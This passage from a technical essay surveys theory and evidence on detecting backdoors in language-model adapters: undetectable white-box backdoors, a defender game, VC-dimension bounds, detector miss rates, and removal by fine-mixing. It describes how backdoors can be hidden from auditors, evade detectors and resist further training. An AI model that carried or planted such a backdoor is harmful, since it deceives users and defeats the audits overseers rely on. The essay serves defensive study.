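In both cases the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. The hidden weights look like ordinary random weights but contain a faint regularity along a secret direction. Moving an input along that direction affects all the hidden units in a coordinated way and changes the answer. For the cosine network, any efficient method of detecting the regularity would also solve the lattice problem.

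A transformer belongs to neither class, because it has many layers and training changes them all. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the white-box construction as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent. Their work does not prove that a language model adapter can carry an undetectable backdoor, but it does show that access to every weight is not enough in general to detect one. Anyone who claims that it is enough for adapters therefore needs an argument specific to adapters.

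### Judging an input instead of a model

Because of this result, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task. Their defender judges a particular input when the model receives it, as WeightWatch does, and never has to pass judgement on a model alone. They describe the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from a known class of yes-or-no functions.
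2. Chance selects a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender gets a full description of one function but never sees the other, and guessing succeeds half the time.

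A defender with unlimited computing power fails with probability proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the class, up to a limit of one half. The VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is, is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect function and uses them to predict the answer on the input in question. A small sample will rarely include an input on which the backdoor changed the answer, so the prediction usually matches the clean function. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function.

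With realistic computing power, whether a defence exists depends on the class of functions. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, none exists for the class of all logical circuits of polynomial size. One of these assumptions is that programs can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. For this class, the defender does hardly better than guessing, even with both the weights and the trigger.

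For some simple classes of functions, a defender can detect the trigger from the function's structure. With small decision trees and uniformly random inputs, a backdoor that affects few inputs must lie deep in the tree, so the defender only has to check how many steps the input takes to reach an answer. However, inspecting parts one at a time can fail. Christiano and colleagues credit Thomas Read with a backdoored logical formula that differs from the clean one on a single input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one-eighth of the time, so the trigger doesn't produce a rare combination at any gate. An auditor who inspects an adapter's directions separately could miss a backdoor for a similar reason.

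The positive results rely on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the clean and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which was the original. On a hub, the uploader of an adapter chooses the trigger, so these guarantees don't apply.

### Does the rank limit help?

An adapter's auditor has two advantages over the defenders in these theorems. The base model is public, and the adapter's rank limits what the attacker can change. The theorems don't cover rank-limited updates to a known model, so they neither guarantee the auditor's success nor rule it out.

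The white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, in their original form, fail against an auditor who knows the base model. Their backdoors are hidden in random weights for which the inspector has no reference copy, whereas an adapter's auditor can see every change. But the auditor still has to distinguish harmful changes from useful ones. The base model can't serve as the clean function f in the game, because a clean adapter also changes the model's answers.

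The rank limit reduces the number of functions available to the attacker, which helps a defender who has unlimited computing power. The VC dimension of a class can't exceed the number of bits needed to specify one of its members. The proof by Christiano and colleagues bounds the defender's failure probability at about 15 × VC dimension × ε. For a model that makes a yes-or-no decision, such as Lelle's security filter, these two bounds can be combined to calculate how rare the affected inputs must be for the defender to succeed 99% of the time. The table assumes 16 bits per number.

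| Trainable numbers | Bits | Affected share of ordinary inputs must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (TinyLoRA) | 208 | 1 in 310,000 |
| 42 million (rank 16, Llama 3.1 8B) | 670 million | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 8 billion (full fine-tuning) | 128 billion | 1 in 190 trillion |

These are worst-case figures, and the real VC dimensions may be much smaller. By this measure, a rank-16 adapter is about 190 times easier to defend against than full fine-tuning, but the guarantee is still of little use. Lelle's poisoned filter responded to any RFC citation, and RFC citations surely appear in far more than one in a trillion ordinary prompts. The guarantee also still assumes a random trigger and unlimited computing power.

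A small adapter could still hold a secret that an auditor with limited computing power couldn't find. Thirteen 16-bit numbers allow about 4 × 10⁶² different adapters, far too many to try, and eight of those numbers could store a 128-bit cryptographic key. To use the key, however, the adapter would also have to make a public model perform a cryptographic check, which nobody designed it to do. The impossibility result for circuits covers a class that contains every small program, and low-rank changes to one fixed transformer may be far less flexible. A theorem about adapters would have to establish whether such changes are flexible enough to hide a backdoor in this way.

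### A filter and a certificate

A filter sorts adapters, with error rates measured on a sample. A certificate of safety is a stronger claim that holds for every attacker and every input within stated limits.

The evidence supports using the existing detectors only as filters. For each model family, WSD's perfect test score is compatible with a miss rate of up to 5.8% on adapters made in the same way as those tested. That limit doesn't apply when an attacker chooses an adapter because it passes. Z-PEFT's AUC of 0.263 on AdaLoRA shows that a filter can fail even when nobody is trying to evade it.

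Filters are still worth using. Suppose a hub has 100 poisoned adapters, ten of which come from attackers who adapt to the detector. If the detector catches 81 of the other 90 and none of the ten, 19 poisoned adapters remain. But ten of those 19 come from the attackers who put in the most effort, so users have no good reason to relax other precautions for an adapter that has passed.

Provable guarantees tend to be narrow. If Ax = 0 for every token of a prompt at every adapted matrix, the adapter has no effect on that prompt, but this proves nothing about other prompts. Goldwasser and colleagues give a broader guarantee for classifiers with numerical inputs. The user averages the classifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input. Any two inputs within a chosen distance then get nearly the same answer, no matter what the attacker did to the weights. This protects only against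 triggers smaller than that distance, and inserting a phrase into a prompt is not a small numerical change.

An uploader could instead supply a cryptographic proof that they trained the adapter with an agreed procedure on agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those is enough to plant their white-box backdoors. Producing the proof would take considerably more computation than the training itself. Someone would still have to inspect the data, because a valid proof of training on poisoned data would certify a poisoned adapter.

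Users can also try to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. Sun and colleagues tested this on a film-review adapter whose backdoor always worked. The best method, fine-mixing, combines the adapted weights with the original pretrained ones and then trains further on clean data. It cut the attack success rate to 7.2%, close to the 4.6% measured on a model with no backdoor. Ordinary accuracy fell from 96.9% to 96.1%. Further training without the mixing step cut the attack success rate to 9.8% and lowered accuracy to 93.9%.

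This isn't a guarantee either, because the attacker had not prepared for it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a neural network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent no longer changes it. Their construction runs three copies of the network and takes a majority vote. An ordinary LoRA adapter can't add copies or layers to the base model, so its maker can't use this construction, but the adapter might resist further training in some other way.
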